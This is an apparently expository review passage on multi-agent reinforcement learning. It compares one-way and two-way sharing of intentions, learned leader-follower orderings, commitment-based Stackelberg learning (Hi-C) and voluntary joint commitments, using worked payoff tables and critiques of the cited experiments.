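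Suppose each agent first forms an intention from its own observation, ũ₁ = π(o₁) and ũ₂ = π(o₂). If both send their intentions and both revise, they play u₁ = π(o₁, ũ₂) and u₂ = π(o₂, ũ₁). Each has then responded to an intention that the other may have dropped, and the team may do worse than if both had kept their original intentions. If only agent 1 announces its action and keeps to it, agent 2 plays u₂ = π(o₂, u₁) and responds to what agent 1 actually does. Röpke and colleagues' protocols avoid the mismatch in the same way, since only one agent leads in each round.

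Randomising helps the cars only a little. If each drops its intention to wait with probability r, exactly one car moves with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half. With one-way sharing, exactly one car can move every time. The cars could also learn a rule, such as that the car on the right goes first, but such a rule already decides who leads.

Another remedy is to keep exchanging intentions until they stop changing. In *Intention Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, 2020), agents spread their initial decisions to their neighbours. According to Liu and colleagues, this converges to a mean-field approximation of the team's joint policy, in which each agent randomises independently but adjusts its probabilities to those of the others. The method did better than earlier ones on several large tasks, so two-way sharing can work. However, independent randomisation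 cannot guarantee that exactly one car moves unless one car's probability of moving has reached one and the other's has reached zero. If each car still has a one-half probability of moving when the exchange ends, they collide in a quarter of cases.

### Learning when a mistake is costly

Liu and colleagues compared no sharing, one-way sharing and two-way sharing in small matrix games, in which two agents each act once and receive the same payoff. The agents explored completely at random while they learned. They solved the games stably with one-way sharing, but with no sharing or two-way sharing their results fluctuated strongly and they failed to find the best pair of actions.

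In *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) developed STEP, a method in which agents decide in a fixed order and each takes into account the actions of those before it. They tested it on the Penalty game, where both agents receive the payoff in the matrix cell selected by their actions.

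| Penalty game | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | k | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 8 | 0 | k |

The penalty k took five values from 0 to −100. The best outcome is (A, C), worth 10, but agent 1 risks the penalty if it plays A while agent 2 is still exploring. Against a partner that plays all three actions equally often, A averages (k + 10)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks better whenever k is below −8.

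The results fit this calculation. In 100 trials, agents that chose simultaneously, using a standard method called MAPPO, always settled on (B, B) unless k was 0. With STEP, the agents reached the best outcome 93 per cent of the time even when k was −100.

One-way sharing immediately removes the follower's uncertainty about the leader's action. A follower that knows the leader has played A can learn separately that C then earns a reward of 10 and A earns −100. Once the follower responds well to every action, the leader's three actions earn 10, 2 and 8, and the leader can safely choose A. Until then, the leader faces the same difficulty as a simultaneous player, because A earns −30 on average against a random partner.

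STEP's agents all share one policy network, so after training each can work out, without messages, what the agents ahead of it will do. The benefit in the Penalty game therefore comes from deciding in order, and a message is one way to tell a follower what its leader has decided.

### Deciding who leads

Two agents have only two possible orders, but a larger team has many more, and the best one may change with the situation. Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a method called the leader-follower forest, which learns the order. The forest is a set of trees in which each agent has at most one direct leader and may have several followers.

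At every time step, the agents build a new forest:

1. Each agent encodes its observation and forms a provisional intention.
2. A neural network uses both to calculate how strongly each agent i depends on every other agent j. This influence weight is wᵢⱼ, and each agent's weights add up to 1.
3. Each agent gets a score, which is the total weight that the other agents place on it minus the total weight it places on them (always 1). The agent with the highest score becomes the first leader.
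4. The algorithm looks for the largest weight that connects an agent outside the forest to one inside it. If this is also the outside agent's largest weight overall, that agent becomes a follower of the agent inside. Otherwise, the remaining agent with the highest score starts a new tree.
5. Step 4 repeats until every agent has a place.

The leaders at the top then choose their actions and send them to their followers. Each follower waits for the actions of all the agents above it in its tree, then chooses its own action and passes it down. It cannot change that action during that time step.

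Four agents with the following invented weights show how the method can split a team into pairs.

| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | −0.1 |

A has the highest score and becomes the first leader. B's weight on A is 0.8, which is the largest weight that any unplaced agent puts on A and the largest that B puts on any agent, so B follows A. The next candidate is C, with a weight of 0.3 on A, but C depends more on D, which hasn't been placed yet. C has the highest remaining score, so it starts a second tree, and D follows C.

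Only intentions have to travel in one direction. All the agents still exchange their encoded observations, which cannot become false when somebody changes plan.

The agents learn in two parts, one of which uses the shared reward to learn which actions to choose. This part treats the value of a joint action as the sum of the agents' individual values plus a term V(s, w) that depends on the state s and the forest w. Each follower's value depends on its leaders' chosen actions, so the follower does not have to guess them while the leaders are still learning.

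The other part learns the influence weights, and treats the whole table of weights as an action. Its reward is

r = V(s, w) + α Σᵢ [vᵢ(after) − vᵢ(before)],

where vᵢ is the gap between the values of agent i's best and second-best actions, with and without the messages. A larger gap means that the agent is more confident in its choice. The forest therefore earns more when the team does well and when messages make agents more certain. An agent can become more certain of a bad action, but Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1, which limits the damage.

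### Hunting in pairs and fighting in StarCraft II

Liu and colleagues first tested the forest on a predator-prey task with eight predators and eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid. Each predator sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. Two adjacent predators that try to catch a prey at the same time earn the team 10 points, but a predator that tries alone loses the team points. If the penalty is 2 points, an attempt gains points on average only if a partner joins in more than one time in six. Early in training, when partners behave almost at random, predators can easily learn to leave the prey alone.

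The forest helped because a follower tried to catch a prey only if its leader had announced that it would too. The team learned quickly and reliably at every penalty tested. CommNet, an earlier method in which agents average their messages, failed once the penalty reached 1.25. NDQ learned the task, but its results varied widely between runs at a penalty of 2. A method in which agents send each other their predicted courses of action also failed.

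These competing methods differ from the forest in many ways, so comparing message orders is more informative about the effect of direction. At a penalty of 2.25, Liu and colleagues compared the learned forest with a random forest, a fixed line in which agents announce their actions one after another, and two schemes in which agents share intentions in both directions.

The line and the learned forest both solved the task. The random forest and one of the two-way schemes did poorly, and the other two-way scheme failed, as did agents without messages. The line learned faster than the learned forest early on, although the learned forest ended with a higher reward. Having to learn who should lead slows a team's early learning, and a fixed order gave much of the benefit without this delay.

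The second test used combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each allied unit. On the four main maps, the agents controlled two to eight units, for example two against 64 weak enemies or three against five. The forest had a higher median win rate than the rival methods on all four maps, over five training runs per method. Liu and colleagues conclude from the shape of the learning curves that the forest also improves learning speed, but they do not report how many steps each method needed to reach a given win rate.

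The same comparison of orders on StarCraft II maps favours the forest more. The forest learned faster than the alternatives and had the highest win rate, followed by the line and then the random forest. The line and random forest, both one-way schemes, also improved on agents without messages, while the two-way schemes performed poorly. Liu and colleagues allowed the two-way schemes three rounds of messages, matching the forest's maximum depth of three levels, so the forest's advantage did not come merely from having more time to communicate.

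One-way sharing still causes delays, because agents lower down have to wait for those above. In a line of eight agents, the last has to wait for seven others. A shallower forest shortens the wait, but if it is too shallow, few agents receive any intentions and the benefit disappears. Limiting the depth and number of trees can also speed up learning, since the agents have fewer possible forests to explore.

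### Messages that carry a plan

A follower that has to prepare several steps ahead may need to know more than the leader's next action. *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Sung, 2021) describes agents that exchange imagined trajectories, which are short forecasts of what each agent expects to see and do. This is the two-way method that failed in Liu and colleagues' predator-prey task.

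To make a forecast, an agent starts from its current observation and action. One network predicts what the other agents will do, and another predicts how the agent's observation will change as a result. The agent applies its current policy to the predicted observation to get its next action, and repeats the process until it has a full plan, which in most experiments is five steps long, including the present one. An attention network learns how much weight to give each step and combines the steps into a message of three to five numbers. The other agents receive the message one time step later.

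The agents do not have to follow their plans, and the plans can be wrong. Kim and colleagues note that plans are least accurate at the start of an episode, before any messages have arrived, and expect them to become more accurate as the agents respond to each other. In one example, three predators start close together, and two plan to go left. After the first exchange of messages, one keeps its plan and the other turns to prey near the centre. Two-way sharing works here because only one of the two changes course, but the method does not guarantee this.

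Two comparisons help separate the effect of the plan from other causes. Agents that sent only their current observation and action did about as well as agents that sent nothing. Agents that made forecasts but kept them private did worse than agents that shared them. Kim and colleagues tested private forecasts only in predator-prey tasks with two and three predators, but the result there suggests that sharing the plan matters more than making it.

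However, the first comparison does not fully isolate the effect of sharing plans. Its agents sent their raw observations and actions, whereas the full method learns to encode messages based on how they affect the other agents. Other learned messages, which contained only past and present information, helped in most of the tasks. They did not help when four predators had to hunt in pairs, but sharing plans still did. This is the best evidence that information about the future helps beyond what past and present information provides.

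The attention weights show how much of a message concerns the future. In a predator-prey task with three predators that could see everything, the current step received a weight of 0.33 and the four future steps together 0.67. The last step received the most weight of the future steps (0.20), perhaps because it shows where an agent is heading. When the predators could see other agents only within a certain range, the nearest future step received the most weight among the future steps (0.22) and the last the least (0.14). Kim and colleagues explain that agents with a limited view need more information about the present.

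Training was slower with seven-step plans than with three- or five-step plans. In the task with four predators, agents that used a simple average in place of the attention network still learned faster than agents without communication, but reached about the same final performance.

### Why plans might reduce the experience agents need

In their survey *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) distinguish between the number of interactions with the environment that learning requires and the number of times an agent has to observe or ask what the other agents do. They argue that messages about the future reduce the first number because agents reach agreement sooner, but increase the second because agents communicate more. This trade-off is worthwhile for robots or cars, because a trial can be slow or dangerous and a message takes few resources to send.

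AORPO, a method that Wang and colleagues describe, adjusts this balance directly. Each agent trains on simulated sequences of events, which must include the other agents' actions. It predicts those actions itself for the first few steps, then requests them from the other agents. The less accurate its predictions about a particular agent have been, the sooner it starts requesting that agent's actions. The method assumes that agents can see the whole state, which is rarely true in practice.

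### A plan in eight symbols

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) report a larger improvement in *Engineered over Emergent Communication in MARL*, which they later renamed *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents on a grid have to occupy two different goals within 200 steps. In the main experiments, each agent sees only the goals within two cells of it. The team earns 1 point when the agents occupy different goals, loses 0.1 when both stand on the same one and loses 0.01 at every step.

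Hill and colleagues compared three systems. In the first, the agents could not communicate. In the second, called Learned Direct Communication, each agent sent one bit at every step and had to learn what to use it for. In the third, called Intention Communication, agents sent a summary of a plan.

In the renamed version of the study, a planning agent combines its observation with its teammate's last message into an internal description of the situation and uses this to choose its real action. In parallel, a transition network predicts the next three internal states, using hypothetical actions drawn from the same policy. An attention network compresses the three states into eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and the teammate receives them at the next step.

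| Grid | No messages (per cent) | One learned bit (per cent) | Plan (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 0 | 30.8 | 99.9 |
| 15 by 15 | 0 | 12.2 | 96.5 |

The differences in success rate are large, but the baselines are weak. On the smaller grid, two agents moving at random would succeed in roughly 3 per cent of episodes, because at any step they have a 2 in 10,000 chance of occupying the two goals. A success rate of zero is therefore a sign that training failed, not that the task is impossible without messages. Agents that wandered until they saw a goal and then stopped on it should end up on different goals fairly often.

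The learned bit made little difference to the success rate in the tests where Hill and colleagues removed it. On a 6 by 6 grid with a vision range of three cells, replacing every message with a zero reduced the success rate only from 31.9 to 30.3 per cent. When the agents could see both goals, the same change reduced it from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent. In effect, the comparison is between agents that share a plan and agents that had barely learned to communicate.

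The plan message also has far more capacity, since its eight symbols with eight values each can carry 24 bits, compared with one bit for direct communication. Capacity alone cannot explain the result, because agents using direct communication did not learn at all when Hill and colleagues gave them larger messages. In the later version, only single symbols with two or three values led to a success rate above 1 per cent. But the plan system also has extra networks to produce its messages, and these could have made a large message easier to learn whether or not it described the future.

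It is also unclear what the message contains. Kim and colleagues train their prediction networks on the difference between predictions and what happens, whereas Hill and colleagues train all their networks only on the team's reward. Nothing in that training pushes the imagined states to match the real future, so the eight symbols could mainly encode where the sender has seen a goal. That information would be very useful to a teammate that can see only two cells away.

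A direct test would keep the message network and its eight symbols but feed the network the current state instead of the imagined states. If the success rate stayed near 100 per cent, the improvement would come from communicating observations better. Sending the plan from a different episode would show whether the teammate uses the message at all.

Hill and colleagues call their method sample-efficient, meaning it learns from little experience. They base this claim on the fact that they trained it within the limits of Google Colab, an online computing service. They report neither the number of training episodes nor learning curves. The study shows a higher final success rate but does not establish faster learning.

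### Sharing plans between cars

A driving study does report a figure for learning speed. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) trained three or four simulated self-driving cars in each of three settings: a highway, an intersection and a lane merge. The cars exchange messages in two rounds at every step. In the first, each car sends its encoded observation and the action probabilities it used at the previous step. In the second, it sends the action probabilities it expects to use over the next two steps. These are announced policies, but the car does not have to follow them.

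On the highway, IntNet reached a high success rate after about 100,000 training episodes, while the other methods needed around 200,000 for similar results. At the intersection, it learned only slightly faster than IC3Net, the optional-message system that Kaman tested. Parada and colleagues averaged the learning curves over three training runs.

The highway comparison is hard to reconcile with the final tests, in which all the IntNet cars reached their destinations in 97.1 per cent of highway episodes, compared with 77.6 per cent for the best rival and 62.6 per cent for cars that did not communicate. If the rivals never matched IntNet's final success rate, the factor of two must refer to a lower rate, which Parada and colleagues do not specify. IntNet's advantage was largest in the lane merge, where its cars succeeded in 93.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 66.1 per cent for the best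 rival and 10.3 per cent for those that did not communicate.

In a preliminary lane-merging test with plans of one to six steps, performance fell and varied more when plans were longer than two steps. Each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors can accumulate, and other drivers may change course in the meantime.

IntNet also processes messages differently from competing methods and sends more information, because the cars share their observations and recent policies as well as their expected actions. Removing only the second round of messages would show how much of the faster learning comes from knowing what the other cars intend to do, but Parada and colleagues do not run this test.

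## Holding a strategy fixed while the other agent adapts

An agent can also commit without sending a message, by playing the same strategy until the other agent has adapted to it. Loftin, Celikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, used this idea in a learning method called Hi-C ("hierarchical learning with commitments"). The leader makes a small change to its strategy, waits while the follower adjusts, and then judges the change by its own payoff. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's payoff function, and the follower doesn't need to know that it is following.

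### What the leader has to estimate

Hi-C applies to games in which a strategy consists of one or more adjustable numbers, such as the quantity a firm produces. Let x be the leader's strategy, y the follower's, f₁(x, y) the leader's payoff and r(x) the follower's best response to x. An agent that treats the other's strategy as fixed improves x by following the slope of f₁(x, y). A leader should instead follow the slope of f₁(x, r(x)), which has two parts:

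∂f₁/∂x + r′(x) · ∂f₁/∂y.

The second part is the indirect effect of a change in x, which alters the follower's response and through it the leader's payoff. Garrido-Merchán identifies this term as the difference between a leader and an agent that moves at the same time as its opponent. Earlier methods calculated r′(x) from the follower's payoff function, so the leader had to know that function. Hi-C estimates both parts together from play. Each leader update has four steps:

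1. For each number in x, the leader draws Δ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. It plays the perturbed strategy x + δΔ, where δ is small, for k plays in a row.
3. The follower continues to learn during these plays.
4. The leader takes its payoff s from the last of them and updates each number: xᵢ ← xᵢ + α · s/(δΔᵢ).

If x is a single number, the leader plays x + δ half the time and x − δ the other half. The leader's payoff once the follower has adapted is g(x) = f₁(x, r(x)). The average of s/(δΔ) is then [g(x + δ) − g(x − δ)]/(2δ), which approaches the slope of g at x as δ shrinks.

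### Why the leader has to wait

Loftin and colleagues tested Hi-C on a Cournot game, a standard economic model of two firms that sell the same good. The leader chooses quantity x and the follower chooses quantity y. Each unit costs 1 to produce and sells for 50 − (x + y), so the leader's payoff is x(49 − x − y) and the follower's is y(49 − x − y). The follower's best response is y = (49 − x)/2, so it produces half a unit less for every extra unit the leader produces.

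In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 16.33 units and earn about 267. The direct part of the leader's slope is zero there, but the indirect part is 8.17, so the leader gains by producing more if the follower has time to cut back. With δ = 1, the leader would earn 274.4 at the higher quantity and 258.1 at the lower one after the follower had adapted, and half the difference is 8.17, which matches the indirect part of the slope.

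With gradient steps of size 0.1, the follower closes 20 per cent of the remaining distance to its best response at each step. After one step, the leader detects only 20 per cent of the indirect effect, a slope of 1.6. After ten steps, it detects 89 per cent. A leader that always measured its payoff after one step would settle at a quantity of about 17.5, close to the Nash equilibrium and well below its best commitment of 24.5. The cooperative protocols give the follower even less time to adapt, because it takes one small step before play and the leader may announce a different action the next time it leads.

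The estimates are also very noisy. In the example with δ = 1, a single estimate is either 274.4 or −258.1, and only their average is close to the true slope. Loftin and colleagues note that the leader can subtract a baseline from s, such as the payoff its unperturbed strategy would earn against the follower's previous response. With a baseline of 266.8, the two estimates become 7.7 and 8.7.

*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) presents a related method in which the leader compares the followers' reactions to its current decision and to a randomly perturbed one. This removes much of the noise, but the leader must measure two reactions for every update.

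### What the theorem guarantees

Loftin and colleagues proved that the leader's strategy converges, with probability one, to the set of points where the slope of f₁(x, r(x)) is zero. The proof rests on five main assumptions:

- The follower has a single best response to each leader strategy, and this response changes smoothly with the strategy.
- Both agents' strategies stay within some bounds.
- The leader's payoff changes smoothly with both strategies.
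- The step size α and the perturbation δ shrink to zero. The sum of α over all updates is infinite, so the leader can travel any distance, but the sum of (α/δ)² is finite, so the noise dies out.
- By the end of each commitment, the follower's distance from its best response is small compared with δ, and this ratio also shrinks to zero.

The last assumption means the leader has to wait longer as it learns. A smaller perturbation changes the leader's payoff less, so the same error in the follower's response distorts the estimate more.

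If the points with zero slope are also isolated and stable under gradient ascent, the leader reaches a local version of a leadership equilibrium, where no small change to its own strategy would benefit it. The theorem describes only the limit of learning and does not bound the number of plays the leader needs.

The first assumption excludes many games with a few discrete actions. In Garrido-Merchán's coin-toss example, the leader's best commitment is an even mixture, the point where the follower switches actions. The leader's payoff drops from 3.5 to 1.5 there, and its slope is never zero. Near the switch, the follower gains almost nothing from changing its action, so a gradient learner adapts very slowly and can appear to have settled when it has not.

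When player 1 leads in Game 2 of the benchmark, the follower's response is smooth, but the leader has nothing to learn because every commitment earns it the same utility.

### How long each commitment lasts

To calculate a sufficient value of k, the leader needs to know something about how fast the follower learns. Loftin and colleagues derive a formula for followers whose payoff curves bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least μ. In the Cournot game, μ is 2. If the follower takes gradient steps of size β, the leader should hold its strategy in update n for

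kₙ = ⌈2(ln δₙ − ln B − p ln n) / ln(1 − βμ)⌉

plays, where the brackets mean rounding up. B is an upper bound on the follower's distance from its best response at any time, and p is a positive number that sets how quickly the follower's error must shrink relative to δ. By the end of the commitment, the follower is within δₙ/nᵖ of its best response.

The following schedule uses the follower step of 0.1 and the perturbation n^−0.6 from the Cournot experiment. The values B = 50 and p = 0.1 are illustrative.

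| Leader update | Perturbation | Follower's largest remaining error | Plays per commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.04 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 79 |

For the first update, ln δ and ln n are both zero, so the formula gives 2 · 3.912/0.223 = 35.1, which rounds up to 36 plays. The commitments then lengthen slowly, because k grows with the logarithm of n.

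The main drawback is that the leader waits a long time between updates, even at the start. Its first 100 updates take about 5,800 plays. In the 5,000 plays of Röpke and colleagues' runs, this leader would update its strategy fewer than 90 times, whereas each agent in their cooperative protocols makes 7,500 updates. The wait would be far longer with a slow follower. If the follower's step were 0.01, the first commitment alone would last 388 plays.

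Some of this waiting is unnecessary in the Cournot game. The formula uses a general bound under which the follower closes only about 11 per cent of the distance to its best response per step, but here it closes 20 per cent, so half as many plays would give the same accuracy. The follower also usually starts much less than 50 units from its best response if the leader has changed its strategy only slightly. A leader that knew less about the follower would have to assume the slowest plausible rate and wait longer.

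However, the perturbation schedule in the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The step sizes α must have an infinite sum while the sum of (α/δ)² stays finite, which is impossible if δ shrinks as n^−0.6. A slower schedule, such as δ = n^−0.25 with α proportional to 1/n, would satisfy both conditions and shorten the hundredth commitment from 64 plays to 50.

### What leading is worth

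In Loftin and colleagues' Cournot experiments, averaged over 32 runs, the leader gradually produced more and the follower cut back. They approached the predicted leadership equilibrium, where the leader produces 24.5 and the follower 12.25. At that equilibrium the leader earns about 300 and the follower about 150, compared with 267 each in the Nash equilibrium.

Alternating leadership does not by itself produce cooperation. If the firms took turns as Stackelberg leader, each would average 225, less than they would earn without any leader. Each could earn 300 if both produced 12.25 units, but neither firm's best commitment leads to that outcome.

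Holding a strategy fixed works better when the leader's favourite outcome is also good for the pair. Gerstgrasser and Parkes give the example of two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they eat apart. Whoever leads picks their favourite and the other follows, so taking turns to lead gives each an average of 1.5. If they chose at the same time and settled on the equilibrium in which both randomise, they would often miss each other and average 0.67.

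The follower in the Cournot game could gain by refusing to adapt. If it kept producing 16.33 units whatever the leader did, a Hi-C leader would learn that expanding does not increase its payoff and would return to 16.33 as well, raising the follower's payoff from 150 to 267. The convergence theorem's assumption that the follower moves to its best response excludes this case, but an agent that looks further ahead might not make that move.

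### Learning who should lead

Röpke and colleagues' agents swap roles after every round. Loftin and colleagues propose that agents could instead learn which role pays better. Each agent keeps one number w and leads with probability sin²(w). Since w starts at zero, both agents almost always follow at first. A role trial then works much like a Hi-C update:

1. Each agent perturbs its w slightly and draws a role.
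2. It keeps this role for a fixed number of plays. A leader uses Hi-C, and a follower takes ordinary gradient steps.
3. It averages its payoff over the trial and divides this by the perturbation to estimate how w should change.

The agents choose their roles independently, so both may lead or both may follow. If both follow in the Cournot game, they reach the Nash equilibrium through ordinary gradient learning. If both lead and hold their strategies fixed over the same periods, neither adapts to the other's perturbation. Each then detects only the direct effect of its own perturbation on its payoff, so they should also reach the Nash equilibrium, but more slowly.

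| Cournot roles | Agent 2 leads | Agent 2 follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 leads** | 267 and 267 | 300 and 150 |
| **Agent 1 follows** | 150 and 300 | 267 and 267 |

Each agent does better by leading, whatever the other does, so both should learn to lead. Neither would then follow, and they would get the Nash payoffs. This is still better than taking turns, but two ordinary gradient learners would reach the same payoffs without the role trials. Loftin and colleagues similarly note that in a fully cooperative task, both agents should learn to follow, because the follower's update is faster.

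Both the seller and the buyer also had higher average payoffs when they led in a later version of the Space Invaders trading experiment. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, trained 25 sellers and 25 buyers as leaders. The seller's average payoff was 3.28 when it led and 1.17 when it followed, and the buyer's was 2.43 and 1.02. The leader and follower roles were fixed, so the experiment does not show which role agents would choose.

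In some games, the agents may never settle on roles. For example, agent A may prefer to lead only when agent B leads, while B prefers to lead only when A follows. Whenever one agent changes role, the other then has a reason to change too. Loftin and colleagues give no convergence guarantee and leave open which games would have one. Even their partial analysis assumes that the long-run result of each pair of roles does not depend on the agents' starting strategies.

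Learning roles also adds more waiting, because each trial must be long enough for the leader to make many updates, and each update already takes dozens of plays. A trial with 100 leader updates would take about 5,800 plays on the Cournot schedule.

### When the follower responds at once

Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that standard learning methods can fail the leader when the follower finds its best response immediately, even though such a follower would remove the waiting that takes up most of Hi-C's time. Their proof covers Q-learning and policy gradient, and uses a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, leader's first.

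| One round | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0 and −1 | −2 and 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1 and −3 | −3 and −2 |

Each agent sees what the other did in the previous round. The leader's best policy is tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the follower's last action. The follower's best response is to cooperate in every round, and the leader gets 0 each time. If the leader uses a fixed rule that does not reward cooperation and punish defection in this way, the follower always defects.

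The leader therefore sees a defection only when its policy has failed to deter one. Cooperating then earns it −2 and retaliating −3, so it learns not to retaliate. It ends up cooperating after every defection, so the follower always defects and the leader gets −2 per round. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show that changing the learning rate or the amount of exploration does not solve the problem.

Methods that score a whole policy by its total reward can avoid this failure, because they do not assign credit to individual actions. Gerstgrasser and Parkes confirmed this with evolutionary strategies, which try varied policies and favour those that do well. Hi-C also scores whole policies, but it tries only small changes. If the leader retaliates against a defection with probability θ and always cooperates after cooperation, then over a long game the follower prefers to cooperate only if θ is above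 one half. Below that, the follower always defects and the leader averages −2 − θ per round, so each small increase in θ makes the leader worse off. A Hi-C leader that started with a low θ would stop retaliating too.

### Making the leader answer questions first

Gerstgrasser and Parkes address this problem with the questions their leader answers before each game. The answers earn no reward themselves, but the learning algorithm credits them with the reward from the whole game that follows. In a ten-round game, a leader that otherwise plays tit for tat gets a reward of 0 if it answers that it would retaliate against a defection and −20 if it answers that it would still cooperate, so it can learn to threaten retaliation.

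Gerstgrasser and colleagues isolate the effect of this credit in a smaller game. The leader and the follower each choose 0 or 1. The leader's reward is twice the follower's number, minus the leader's own number, and the follower is rewarded for matching the leader. The follower queries the leader's policy once and copies the sampled action. The leader then draws a new action from the same policy.

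If the leader chooses 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − p = p, so it should always choose 1. But during play, choosing 1 lowers the leader's payoff by 1 and cannot change what the follower has already decided. An update that credits only the actions in play therefore estimates the slope of the expected payoff in p as −1. Also crediting the follower's answer adds 2, which gives the correct slope of 1.

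In 25 runs of 1,000 updates each, leaders that received credit for their answers reached an average expected payoff of 0.989, compared with 0.011 for leaders that did not. The experiment demonstrates the bias for one simple learning rule, and other training methods may not need this credit. The same bias affects leaders' announcements in cooperative action communication.

The remedy works only if the leader uses the same policy to answer questions and to play. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in a five-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, including −1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for defecting against a cooperator. Leaders that could tell questions from play answered that they would reward cooperation, then defected in every round, earning 0 per round. Leaders that could not tell them apart earned −0.8 per round, the payoff for defecting in the first round and cooperating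 afterward. The first group earned more only because they could play differently from how they had answered.

The leader's results also depend on whether rewards count while the follower is learning. In another test, the follower took ten practice games to learn its response. One joint choice gave the leader 2 and the follower only 0.001, so the follower was slow to learn it. The alternative gave the leader 1 and the follower 2. When only the final game counted, the leader obtained 2 in all 25 runs. When the practice games counted too, it obtained 2 in only 5 runs, and in none when it also lost 5 points for a mismatch.

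Hi-C avoids this distortion by using only the last payoff of each commitment in its update. But the leader still receives the earlier payoffs, so a leader that cares about its total reward may reasonably prefer a commitment that the follower can learn quickly.

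## Joint plans that bind only if everyone accepts

In the binding protocols described so far, one agent commits and the other responds. Such commitments do not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates (C) or defects (D), and each cell shows player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | −1 and −1 | −3 and 0 |
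| **Player 1: D** | 0 and −3 | −2 and −2 |

If player 1 commits to C, player 2 defects and player 1 gets −3. Player 1's best commitment is therefore D, and both get −2. Player 1 would do better if it could commit to C only if player 2 does too. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that allows this, called differentiable commitment learning (DCL).

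### One round of play

Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent observes the state of the game and proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the joint plan they form.
3. If everyone accepts, all agents must play what they proposed. If anyone rejects the plan, each agent chooses its action freely.

An agent learns a separate policy for each stage: one for making proposals, one for accepting them, and a fallback for rounds without an agreement. The acceptance policy depends on the state and the proposals, while the other two depend only on the state. A rejected proposal therefore doesn't affect how the agents play that round.

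Game theorists had already shown that conditional commitments can make cooperation stable. But Zhu and colleagues point out that those schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code. A DCL agent reveals only the action it proposes and whether it accepts the plan.

### Why cooperation becomes an equilibrium

Suppose both players propose C, accept the plan (C, C), reject any plan in which they alone cooperate, and defect if there is no agreement. Each then gets −1. If player 1 proposes D instead, player 2 rejects the plan and defects, so player 1 gets −2 at best. The same happens if player 1 proposes C and then rejects the plan. Neither player can gain if only it changes its policies, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

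Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If player 2 always proposes D and defects when there is no agreement, player 1 faces a defector whatever it does and can get no more than −2. The agents still have to find the better equilibrium by learning.

Because each agent can reject a plan, none has to accept less than it would get without one. In Game 5 of Röpke and colleagues' benchmark, agents stuck at (R, R) would both accept a move to (M, M), because both would be better off. In Game 4, agents that already play (M, M) would stay there. Player 2 would reject both a move to (L, L) and a plan to alternate between the two equilibria, because it would get less from either. Requiring acceptance could thus move agents out of a bad equilibrium, but it would not produce the compromise that self-interested leaders reached by taking turns. Zhu and colleagues tested only games with single-number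 payoffs.

### Learning from the others' acceptance

Each agent learns a value Q for every joint action, which includes the rewards that follow later. If everyone accepts a plan m with probability A(m), an agent's expected return from that plan is

A(m) · Q(m) + [1 − A(m)] · Q(fallback),

where Q(fallback) is the average value of play without an agreement. The agent adjusts all three policies to raise this return.

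The fallback policy learns only from rounds without an agreement. An agent's decision to accept matters only if all the others accept. When they do, the agent becomes more likely to accept plans for which Q(m) is higher than Q(fallback). A proposal affects both the return from the plan and how likely the others are to accept it. To estimate the effect on acceptance, an agent differentiates through the others' acceptance policies, which shows how a small change in its proposal would change each agent's probability of accepting and, as a result, its own return. Since proposals and decisions are discrete, Zhu and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations for this calculation.

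A Hi-C leader has to wait to see how the follower responds, whereas a DCL agent calculates the response from a model of the other agent. Agents have direct access to each other's policies in the centralised version of DCL and estimate them from past play in the decentralised version. Even in the decentralised version, each agent also learns the others' values from the rewards those agents received, so DCL, unlike preference communication, does not keep preferences private.

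It is unclear how much the calculation through other agents' policies contributes. An ordinary policy gradient already accounts for acceptance, because the return after a proposal depends on whether the others accepted it. Zhu and colleagues add the terms for acceptance to this gradient, which appears to count the same effect more than once. They describe the result as unbiased, but it probably gives too much weight to getting a proposal accepted, which could even help the agents cooperate. None of the reported experiments tests the method without these terms.

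The prisoner's dilemma shows why the agents need to learn what to reject before they can learn what to propose. Let player 1 propose C with probability p and player 2 with probability r, and suppose both defect without an agreement. If each player accepts every plan half the time, a plan binds in a quarter of the rounds and player 1 expects

−2 + (2r − p)/4.

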